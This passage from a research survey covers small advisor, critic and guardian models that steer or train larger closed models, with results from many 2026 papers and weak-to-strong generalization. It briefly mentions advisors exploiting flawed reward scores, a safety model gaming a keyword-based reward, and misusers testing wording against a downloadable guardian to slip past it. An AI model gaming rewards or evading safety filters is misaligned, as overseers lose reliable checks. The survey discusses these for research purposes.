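2. The closed model answers the request once with each piece.
3. A program gives every answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct tax calculation and 0 for a wrong one.
4. A training algorithm called GRPO makes advice that beat the group's average more probable, and advice that fell below it less probable.

If three of eight pieces of advice lead to a correct answer, the average reward is 0.375. Each successful piece then counts for +0.625 and each of the others for −0.375, before GRPO rescales the numbers. The calculation uses only the rewards, so the advisor can improve without access to the closed model's weights or probabilities. But if all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the advisor learns nothing from that request. Training therefore needs tasks that the closed model sometimes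 gets right and sometimes wrong.

In this two-step form, the advisor has to predict what advice will help the large model. The three-step form makes this easier because the large model attempts the task first. The advisor then comments on the attempt, and the large model writes a revised answer. Asawa and colleagues found that this worked better on complicated tasks. They also expected it to limit the damage from bad advice, because the large model already has its own answer to start from. The three-step form requires two answers from the large model for every request, but during training a program can collect the first attempts once and reuse them.

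For tasks with many steps, such as fixing a bug in a software project, the advisor gives new advice as the work goes on. In the experiments, it read the large model's last five actions and their results, then advised it on the next five. Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the large model decide when to request advice, which should have saved money, but the strongest models hardly ever requested any.

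### Training on a cheap model first

Training an advisor requires many answers from the closed model. With 200 example requests, 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice per request, the closed model has to answer 200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 times. Asawa and colleagues estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a call with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 5.6 cents, so 32,000 calls would cost about $1,800, plus the cost of reasoning tokens.

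They avoided most of this expense by training each advisor with a cheap closed model and then using it, unchanged, with an expensive one. This is possible because advice is ordinary text that any model can read. The advisors were small Qwen models. The three tasks were calculating taxes from a person's details and the official instructions, translating into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and fixing software faults in fewer steps:

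| Task | Cheap model alone | With untrained advisor | With trained advisor | Frontier model alone | With the same trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, % correct (GPT-4.1 mini, then GPT-5.2) | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Translation, similarity to a reference (GPT-4o mini, then GPT-5) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software, average steps, fewer is better (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 Pro) | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 31.7 | 26.3 |

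The tax result is the most impressive, but it rests on only 25 test problems from the easiest level, so the gain for GPT-5.2 amounts to between four and five problems. With the trained advisor, even GPT-4.1 mini did better than GPT-5.2 alone. The untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by almost 13 points, even though this task used the three-step form, so having a first attempt to fall back on evidently doesn't protect the large model from poor comments.

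In the software task, the untrained advisor saved the most steps, but the share of faults that Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the advisor brought that share back to 61.2% and kept nearly all the savings. Training also changed the advice a good deal. For a fault in how a program reported statistics, the untrained advisor wrote a multi-part plan that included a guess at the solution, while the trained one gave a single search command to find where the program defined the statistics. With the trained advisor, Gemini 3 Pro took 17% fewer steps and fixed as many faults as before. All the faults came from one Python library, so a customer would probably have to train a separate advisor for a different project.

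The advisor improved GPT-4o mini's translations a great deal but GPT-5's only slightly. GPT-5 alone already scored higher than GPT-4o mini with advice, and not far below a human expert's 51.6. GPT-5 probably already had most of the knowledge of Kalamang that the advisor had learned. Training an advisor produced no significant gain in ordinary mathematics, where GPT-4o mini already had most of the knowledge it needed.

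Advisors trained with one company's model also helped models from other companies. One trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash cut GPT-5's average from 8.1 steps to 7.1, and the translation advisor raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 40.2 to 45.1. To see how much a customer loses by not having the weights, Asawa and colleagues compared advice with direct training on an open Qwen model. Direct training raised the model's translation score from 31.2 to 42.4. Advice from a smaller Qwen model raised it to 39.0, achieving about 70% of that gain.

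### Learning what a particular person wants

Advisor Models did best at matching personal preferences. In one experiment, five named users each wanted book and film reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words. Neither model was told these lengths. The reward was 1 for a review of exactly the right length and decreased with distance from that length.

At first the advisor made up preferences, recommending a review of 500 to 600 words for a user called Matei, who wanted ten. By the end of training it recommended eight to ten words. GPT-4o mini with this advisor earned an average reward of 0.94. In a similar test on reading level, it matched the user's preference 99.6% of the time. The advisors also raised GPT-5's rewards from 40–60% of the maximum to at least 85%.

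Asawa and colleagues compared the advisor with a prompt that listed every user's true preference. The advisor did better, and the difference was large with 100 users, where the average reward was 0.85 with the advisor, 0.63 with the list and 0.62 with no guidance. However, someone who already knows the preferences could have a program add only the current user's preference to the prompt. The advisor is useful when nobody has written the preferences down and users can only say how much they like each result.

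Much of what people want from alignment is easier to judge in an answer than to specify in advance. A school might find it easier to rate a hundred answers than to write a complete policy on how a tutor should respond to a frustrated child. A program or another model can check length and reading level, but it is much harder to score whether a tutor followed a rule about when to withhold an answer from a child. An advisor trained on an unreliable score would learn to write advice that exploits the score's errors.

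### Finding advice that changes the result

A reward at the end of a long task doesn't show which piece of advice was at fault. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large model that books flights. The model searches reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number, so the booking fails. In hindsight, one could improve the advisor's comments on both steps, but better advice about the search would change nothing because the large model already searches well. Training on that advice would still change the advisor's weights, which can make its advice worse elsewhere.

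Their method looks for the pieces of advice that seem to have mattered. After the task, the advisor reads what the large model actually wrote and computes how probable that text was, once with its advice in view and once without:

> influence = average over tokens of [ log-probability with advice − log-probability without advice ]

The small model computes these probabilities for the large model's text, so the provider doesn't have to return any. If the influence is close to zero, the advice probably made little difference, and the method doesn't train on that correction. Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold by repeating the calculation with advice from unrelated tasks and choosing the value that 95% of the resulting influence scores fall below.

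They tested advisors with 8 billion weights on two closed models from 2026. The task was to use software tools correctly over several turns, sometimes with a tool or a piece of information missing. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Source of advice | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Small Qwen model, untrained | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| A second copy of the large model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
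| Small Qwen model, trained on rewards | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Small Qwen model, trained with AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

Training on rewards alone, as in Advisor Models, improved results by about four points, while AdviSD improved them by eight to ten. AdviSD's small advisor also helped more than a second copy of the large model did. Most of AdviSD's extra gain disappeared when Agrawal and colleagues trained on a random selection of the same number of corrections. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to steer a current commercial model, since both companies supplied only text.

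A cheaper approach, described in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), avoids the repeated trials with the large model. A teacher model supplies the advice for each training example, and the small advisor learns to produce it from the request alone. The researchers still need the large model to choose the final version of the advisor, because they judge each version by how much its advice improves the large model's results, not by how closely it matches the teacher's wording.

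### Taking turns in one chain of reasoning

An advisor's text reaches the large model before it starts or between its answers. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small model instead writes part of the reasoning. The large model begins with up to 256 tokens, the small model, called the teacher, continues for up to 2,048, and the two alternate until one of them ends the reasoning. The large model always writes the final answer.

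At every handover, a program turns the reasoning so far into plain text and retokenizes it for the next model. It places the text where that model's own reasoning would go, so the model continues as if it had written all of it.

The large model is not used in training. Instead, the teacher trains with a frozen copy of itself, which writes the final answer. The reward depends mainly on whether that answer is correct, and training changes only how the teacher writes its own passages. The aim is to make the teacher write passages that help another model, whether or not the teacher could solve the problem alone.

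In the main experiments, the teacher was Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. It is small only by comparison, with 276 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Liang and colleagues tested it on 96 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. They paired it with two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Nemotron 3 Ultra from Nvidia:

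| Large model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Change in estimated cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +11.5 | +21% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, medium reasoning | +17.7 | +65% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, full reasoning | +5.2 | +14% |

Part of these gains may come from how the program handled the length limit rather than from the teacher's ideas. When the shared reasoning reached its limit, the program ended it and asked for an answer. A large model working alone got no such prompt, and an attempt that ran out of space counted as a failure. For this reason, Liang and colleagues say that their comparison covers the whole procedure. A test with an untrained teacher would have separated the two effects, but they report none with Kimi or Nemotron.

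One test used Inkling, the larger model in the teacher's own family. Inkling solved 75.0% of the puzzles alone, 66.7% with an untrained teacher, and 76.0% with a trained one, a gain of one puzzle over working alone. At that stage, training had done little more than undo the harm caused by the teacher interrupting a better model. After further training, and with three attempts at each puzzle, the pair's best result was 81.6%, while Inkling's best result alone was 78.1%.

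A smaller experiment showed that training a model to solve problems can make it worse at guiding another model. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights solved 96.9% of a set of mathematics problems by itself, and 93.0% when it took turns with an untrained model with 1.7 billion weights. After the small model had ordinary training in solving problems, the score fell to 89.8%. With the Allspark teacher it rose to 96.1%, still slightly below what the larger model scored alone. On a test of logical reasoning, the same teacher raised the score from 81.2% to 82.8%, or two more correct answers.

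The large model can also adopt the teacher's mistakes. The 4-billion-parameter model, working alone, correctly wrote a program that spells out numbers up to 99. In the shared version, the teacher wrote a list of the words for the tens but put them in the wrong positions. The larger model built its program around that list, and the program spelled 99 as "eighty-nine".

Allspark needs to stop the large model in the middle of its reasoning, read what it has written, add to it and start the model again. Anyone can do this with Kimi or Nemotron, because their weights are public. With a closed service that hides its reasoning, a user can only start the model. If the teacher's passage were put in the prompt instead, the large model would read it as a message from the user and begin a separate chain of reasoning that the teacher can't see. Agents offer a partial substitute, because their actions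 and the results are visible even when the reasoning isn't, so an advisor can comment between actions.

### Advice that the large model ignores or follows too readily

Unlike an adjustment to the logits, advice may have no effect. *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026) examined an agent that consulted several specialist models during long tasks. The agent's next action departed from its plan in 3 of the 12 rounds in which the specialists recommended something different, and in 30 of the 75 rounds in which they confirmed the plan. The numbers are small, but they show no sign that the advice affected what the agent did next.

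In the experiments reported in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), the large models followed most advice exactly or in part, but they benefited from different kinds. On research questions, one model gained most from advice about what to search for, and the other from being told to answer with the evidence it already had. An advisor that suits one closed model may therefore be less useful after the provider replaces that model, even though the new one can still read the advice.

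A model that follows advice too readily can do worse than one that ignores it. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested how a model responds when told that its answer to a chemistry problem is wrong, whether or not it is. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. The loss was greatest after preference tuning, which commercial chat models also undergo.

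At these rates, the critic would have to be very accurate. If a large model is right 80% of the time and the critic objects to every mistake, repairing 6% of the mistakes would add 1.2 percentage points to the model's accuracy. If the model also abandons 27% of the correct answers that the critic objects to, that gain disappears once the critic objects to about 6% of the correct answers. A small model would struggle to be that accurate on problems it can't solve itself. The rates come from models trained for chemistry and from feedback that gave no reasons, so a general model given specific criticism might do much better.

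A stronger large model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Opera* (2026) had a critic write notes for programming agents while they worked. Compared with weaker models, stronger models solved more tasks with the notes that they would otherwise have failed, but they also failed more tasks that they would otherwise have solved. The researchers suggest that stronger models act on feedback more readily, which makes an unnecessary correction more harmful. This is a reason to let the advisor stay silent, as AdviSD does, instead of requiring a comment at every step.

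Even a model that usually follows advice does so only within its provider's rules. A customer's advisor can prompt a closed model to be stricter than usual, but it can't reliably unlock behavior that the provider has trained the model to refuse. A corrector like Aligner has more control because the user sees its text instead of the large model's. It can remove a sentence that the large model wrote despite advice to leave it out. But the small model's errors also reach the user, because no later step catches them.

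### Evidence on safety and honesty

Most experiments with advisors measured task scores or simple preferences. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to alignment in the usual sense. Many companies place a small safety model in front of a large one and refuse any request that it flags. This blocks some legitimate requests, such as a factual question about reproductive health. In this paper, the small model, GuardAdvisor, instead explains its concern, and a program adds the explanation to the request before the large model answers.

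GuardAdvisor also looks for two problems in harmless requests. One is honesty, as when a user asks for live weather data that the model can't see and might invent. The other is robustness, which means coping with typing errors and odd spacing. Huang and colleagues compared answers from GPT-4o mini with and without the added explanation, using three different models to write it. The figures are percentages of comparisons, and the remainder were ties:

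| Model that wrote the explanation | Honesty: better with it | Honesty: better without | Robustness: better with it | Robustness: better without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 68.8 | 28.0 | 63.1 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.0 | 33.6 | 46.1 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 44.1 | 39.5 | 59.1 |

This is some of the best evidence that text from a small model can make a closed model more honest. Training the advisor for the job mattered more than its general ability, since GPT-4o was the least useful of the three advisors and made the answers less robust. But GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and it could get most of the honesty benefit by warning itself, so a good standing instruction might have achieved much of that benefit too.

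The evidence on harmful requests is less direct, because the main comparison of answers covers only honesty and robustness and doesn't show how often the large model gave a safe answer after a warning. GuardAdvisor recognized 86% of harmful requests and correctly passed 95% of harmless ones. The other 14% of harmful requests would reach the large model without a warning, and the only protection would be that model's own safety training. GuardAdvisor adds little delay, about 3% when one request in a hundred is harmful. People who want to misuse a model would look for wording that gets past the guardian, and they would find it more easily if they could download the guardian and test their attempts on it.

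This kind of safety training can also go wrong in the small model. After learning only from examples, GuardAdvisor recognized 98% of harmful requests but wrongly flagged nearly a third of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning on more varied data corrected most of these errors. An early version of the reward checked for matching keywords, so the model could score well by labeling a request "harmful" while explaining why it was harmless.

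*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general form of supervision. A strong model answers, a weak model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. This is the three-step form of Advisor Models, but with an untrained critic. Jin and colleagues argue that a weak model can often give useful guidance, such as noting that an answer ignores one of the problem's conditions, even when it couldn't solve the problem or judge a full solution.

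They tested the idea on open models. The accuracy of a single answer, in percent, was:

| Test | Strong model alone | After criticism by the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 71.7 | 75.0 |

The gains are two problems out of 60 in mathematics and about three questions out of 198 in science. IFEval, which Jin and colleagues call an alignment test, checks whether an answer meets requirements such as a word limit or a set format. It doesn't test whether a model is honest or refuses to help with a crime, although a model that can't keep to a word limit is unlikely to keep to a subtler rule.

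It is also unclear how much of the IFEval gain came from the criticism. Jin and colleagues gave the strong model the worst critiques they had, where possible ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The strong model met every instruction in at least one of 16 answers for 78% of requests on its own, 88% with the bad critiques and 91% with the ordinary ones. Most of the gain therefore remained even with misleading criticism, which suggests that it came mainly from the chance to write a second draft. On the science questions, by contrast, the bad critiques removed the whole gain.

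*CritICL* (2026) collects a small model's failed solutions with critiques of what went wrong, then adds the most relevant critiques to the stronger model's prompt. This worked better than adding the same number of correct solutions. The strong model writes only one answer, which avoids the risk of changing a correct answer to a wrong one during revision.

Jin and colleagues don't report what happens when the strong model revises its answer without a critique. The chemistry study measured the effect of feedback against a control of that kind, a neutral request to review the answer. Anyone considering an advisor or a critic for a closed model can use a few hundred of their own requests to compare answers written with the small model's comments, with a fixed instruction of similar length, and with a plain request for a second draft.

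## Training a strong model on a weak model's signals

The methods described so far leave the large model's weights unchanged, so the small model has to help with every answer. A small model can instead help train the large one, which then works by itself at its usual speed and price. This requires the ability to change the large model's weights, but not access to its log-probabilities while it is in use.

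### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the term and the standard experiment. They worked at OpenAI and were concerned about future models that are more capable than the people who supervise them. A person can't reliably tell whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run, and a model trained on that person's judgments might learn the mistakes in them. To study the problem with existing models, they put a small model in the person's place:

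1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

The result is the share of the gap that the large model recovers:

> share recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

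Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 80% when trained with correct labels. If the large model scores 70% when trained with the small model's labels, it has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%, of the gap. A recovery of 0% means the large model does no better than the small one, and 100% means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

The gap here is measured from the small model, while the gap reported for proxy-tuning was measured from the untuned large model. On the mathematics test with Llama 2, steering closed 53% of the gap as Liu and colleagues measured it, but only 31% when measured from the small tuned model.

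A large pretrained model can do better than the labels it learns from. Burns and colleagues explain that it already knows most of what it needs, and the labels mainly show it which task to perform. The small model's mistakes were also hard to copy. Larger students agreed with their teacher's wrong labels less often than smaller students did, although the training rewarded them for agreeing.

The experiments used untuned models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

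| Task | Share recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding confidence, which raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% with some teachers close to the student in size | training models of intermediate size in turn |
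| Predicting which chatbot answer people preferred | about 10%, almost never over 20% | first training on the text of the answers, which added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence reward is an extra term in the training objective that strengthens the large model's own predictions, even where they contradict the weak teacher's labels. It made results slightly worse for smaller students.

The preference task had the worst result. It is also the closest to alignment, because companies train chatbots with models that predict people's preferences. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models unless the methods improve.

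Training for too long also reduced accuracy. When the large model was much bigger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once, because it had begun to learn the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 points more than training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels.

Burns and colleagues describe their methods as proofs of concept, since none of them worked in every setting. They also give two reasons why the results may be too optimistic. Because models learn from human text, a future model may imitate human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes. The pretraining text also probably contained questions like those in the language tasks, which would make the knowledge needed to answer them unusually easy to draw out.

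### Who can change the weights

Labels are plain text, and each model processes them with its own tokenizer, so this method works even if the large model's vocabulary and probabilities are hidden. But training changes the large model's weights, which only the provider can do, either for itself or for customers of a tuning service. According to TrustList, OpenAI has no such service for GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers can't train that model on a small model's labels.

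A tuning service that accepts only examples would allow plain training on weak labels but not the confidence reward, which changes the training objective. On the language tasks, when the two models differed most in size, plain training recovered about 25% of the performance gap, while adding the confidence reward recovered nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues could change the objective because they were training their own company's models. The newer experiments below used open-weight models, so they don't show what a customer could achieve through a tuning service either.

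On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues left the large model's weights unchanged and put five examples with the small model's labels into its prompt. Customers of a text-only service could do the same. With the largest models, this matched or beat plain training on weak labels, though training with the confidence reward still did better. Prompting worked less well with smaller models, and Burns and colleagues suspect that their tasks favored it because the models had probably seen similar ones in pretraining.

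### Training on what changed in a small model

A label gives the large model one piece of information about a whole example, but the log-ratio between the tuned and untuned versions of a small model can act as a reward for every token. In 2026, several groups began using this reward to train larger models, mainly to save money, since reinforcement learning is much cheaper on a small model.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, call their method Direct-OPD. It starts with a small model before and after reinforcement learning, and repeats these steps:

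1. The large model writes an answer to a training problem.
2. Both small models read the answer and, at each step, give their probabilities for the tokens that the large model considered most likely.
3. Each of those tokens gets a reward, which is the logarithm of the small model's probability after training divided by its probability before.
4. The program updates the large model to favor tokens with a positive reward, while a penalty keeps it close to its original predictions.

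Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of writing "Wait" at some point from 0.02 to 0.06, and lowered "So" from 0.30 to 0.24. The reward is log(0.06/0.02) ≈ 1.10 for "Wait" and log(0.24/0.30) ≈ −0.22 for "So". The large model becomes more likely to stop and check its work at such points.

In theory, the best solution is the large model's original probability for each answer multiplied by a power of the small pair's ratio. Proxy-tuning approximates this same distribution. The program takes a similar shortcut by rewarding each token only for its own ratio, without accounting for what the token leads to later in the answer.

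The small model in the main experiment had 1.5 billion weights, and reinforcement learning had raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 28.5% to 51.3%. The larger models' scores, in percent, were:

| Large model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion weights | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
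| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The 4-billion and 7-billion models were already better than the small trained model, and they still improved. But directly training the 7-billion model to imitate the small one lowered the larger model's 2024 score from 56.7% to about 50%. The log-ratio avoids this because it leaves out whatever the small model did before its training.

Direct-OPD took about four hours on eight graphics chips. In a separate comparison, Feng and colleagues trained the small model themselves, which took about 160 hours on 32 chips, then transferred the change to the 7-billion-parameter model. This gave better results than training the larger model directly for the same number of reinforcement learning steps, which took about 320 hours.

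The reward becomes unreliable when the large model writes text that neither small model would be likely to write. This probably explains why training on longer answers lowered scores. After 40 updates, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.8% on the two AIME tests when it trained on answers of up to 2,000 tokens, and 45.6% with up to 6,000. The theory also assumes that the small model's training reached the best possible solution for its reward. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), a follow-up, doesn't make this assumption.

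Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use proxy-tuning itself as the teacher. Their method, W2S-OPD, steers a frozen copy of the large model with the small pair, then trains the large model to match the copy's predictions on answers that the large model wrote. After that, the large model can produce the steered predictions without the pair. In the main experiment, a pair with 4 billion weights taught a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion. The average scores, in percent, were:

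| Model | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| Small model after it | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Large model at the start | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Large model, trained to imitate the small one | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Large model, trained with W2S-OPD | 51.8 | 60.9 |

In mathematics, the large model gained almost 35 points but ended only three points ahead of the small model that taught it. In programming, the small model still scored slightly higher. Yu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a large model trained directly with reinforcement learning, so we can't calculate the share of the gap recovered. Training only on mathematics did not damage the large model's other abilities. Its score rose from 38.9% to 56.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond and from 26.3% to 27.0% on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

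The pair can also be two ordinary models of different sizes. Yu and colleagues used the difference between a model with 4 billion weights and one with 0.6 billion, which shows roughly what greater size adds. This raised the large model's mathematics score from 17.0% to 23.0%, although both small models were worse than the large one.

The small pair has less influence in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026). In its method, OPRD, the large model does its own reinforcement learning, with a program that checks whether each answer is correct. The check produces an update, a list of changes to the large model's token scores. OPRD enlarges the part of the update that lies along the small model's learned change.

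Suppose the update is +3 along the small model's change and +4 in an unrelated direction. Doubling the first part gives +6 and +4, so the large model learns faster where the checker's signal matches the small pair's change. If the first part is −3, doubling it gives −6, and the large model moves away from the small model's behavior faster. If the update is zero, it stays zero, so the small pair can't change the large model by itself.

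With teachers of about 4 billion weights and students of about 8 billion, OPRD brought the students to their teachers' level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the students then surpassed their teachers. This makes OPRD safer than following the small pair directly, but it requires a reliable checker, which is much easier to build for mathematics than for honesty.

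As Liang and colleagues point out, all three methods collect answers from the strong model and update its weights. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | What the small models supply | What the method needs from the large model, besides changing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training on weak labels | one label per example | nothing |
| Direct-OPD | a reward for each likely token | its answers and its likeliest tokens at each step |
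| W2S-OPD | a logit difference at each step | its answers and its logits |
| OPRD | a direction of change at each step | its answers, its logits and a checker's verdict on each answer |

An outsider can collect a closed model's answers through the ordinary service, but the rest of the procedure has to run where the weights are. A tuning service could support a simpler version by letting customers supply a program, such as a pair of small models, that scores complete answers. If a service accepts only examples, the customer could sample several answers to each request, use the small pair to select the best one, and submit the selected answers for tuning. Either approach would lose the token-by-token detail that makes the newer methods fast.

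### How the size of the teacher matters

In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 teacher-student pairs of Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Only the teachers had been through reinforcement learning in mathematics. Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student's best score was higher than the teacher's.

A small teacher still limited the student's accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter student peaked at 77.7% accuracy with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with a teacher of its own size. With the smallest teachers, accuracy also fell after the peak while the reward from the teacher kept rising, the same over-optimization that affects best-of-N. Someone training a model this way would need a separate test with known correct answers to decide when to stop.

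Most of these runs trained the student to imitate the teacher, the method that had made Feng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model worse. The results probably differ because Feng and colleagues' model could already reason at length, while Bao and colleagues' students had only basic training in following instructions and had more to gain. Using the log-ratio instead of imitation helped mainly when the teacher was smaller than the student.

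Bao and colleagues also tried passing the skill up through models of intermediate size. This had helped in Burns and colleagues' chess experiment, but here every chain did worse than learning directly from the smallest teacher. When two teachers had the same test score, the student tended to learn more from the smaller one. A teacher's score therefore only partly predicts how much a larger model can learn from it.

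### Training across vocabularies

Labels work with any vocabulary, but rewards for individual tokens only work for tokens that both models have. This is less of a problem in training than in steering, because a training program can skip the places where the tokens don't match and use the rest, while a steering program has to handle every token as the model writes it.

*Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much text is left out when a student trains only on tokens that correspond exactly to one of the teacher's. In three pairs of models from different families, the vocabularies overlapped by 39% to 65%, but 86% to 97% of the tokens the students wrote had an exact match. Adding a training signal for the remaining text lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points in all 18 settings tested.

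In *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) convert the teacher's probabilities instead. For each teacher token, their program finds the longest student token that it begins with, and adds the teacher token's probability to that student token. If the teacher gives "bell" a probability of 0.17 and "bells" 0.09, and the student has only "bell", then "bell" gets 0.26. This method closed 34% to 44% of the gap between teacher and student. It needed an exception for spaces and tabs, because tokenizers group them differently. Without the exception, one student's success rate in programming fell from 49% to 9%.

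Both papers cover teaching a small model from a larger or stronger one. Token matching should also work in the other direction, but it requires the large model's tokenizer. A provider that used a customer's pair of small models to train its own model could match tokens internally and keep its vocabulary secret.

### From open models to closed ones

The original experiment used closed models, so training on weak labels can work on them. But OpenAI's researchers started from untuned models and controlled the whole training process. A customer of a tuning service would start from a model the provider has already tuned, and would have to accept the provider's training procedure.

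Extensive pretraining, which commercial models have had, appears to help. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, saved at different points during pretraining. Early versions failed to surpass their weak teachers, and the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly later in pretraining.

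Their theory explains this by the better starting point that pretraining gives the strong model. A model that starts close enough to the right solution can move toward it until the teacher's errors stop further progress, whereas a model that starts at random can fail even with correct labels. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) reach a similar conclusion for small two-layer networks, where weak supervision draws out features that the strong model had already partly learned.

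Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can beat its teacher in simple linear models even when the two are equally capable and neither has been pretrained. The student's success there depends on the number of labels. With too few, it learns too little, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's errors. They cite a large study of language models in which adding more labels from the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long on weak labels. It adds that the weak model should be well calibrated. For example, answers it gives a 70% probability should be right about 70% of the time.

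Customers of a tuning service could act on these findings without seeing inside the large model, because they choose the small model, can check its calibration, and decide how many examples to upload. They could start with a few hundred examples and add more only while the tuned model keeps improving on a test whose labels people have checked.

The theories also suggest which kinds of behavior a weak teacher can pass on. A large model has probably learned a good deal about honesty or politeness from its pretraining text, so imperfect labels may be enough to bring that knowledge out. But it won't have learned a school's own rule about when a tutor may reveal an answer, so it is less able to detect wrong labels. For local rules like this, the small model's labels would need to be much more accurate.

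For the log-ratio methods, all the evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion weights. Some of it is encouraging for stronger models. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the best large model gained the fewest points on the 2024 AIME, but it also had the fewest errors to correct. Each of the three large models made 15% to 19% fewer errors, so the benefit didn't clearly shrink as the models improved. Still, the best of them had only 4 billion weights, and a commercial flagship has usually had far more reinforcement learning than any small model could pass on.

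The tests also covered mostly mathematics, logic and programming, where a program can check whether the answer is right. They don't show whether a small pair tuned for honesty or for a company's safety rules could train a much larger model to do the same. The closest evidence from a closed model is Burns and colleagues' preference task, where plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap.
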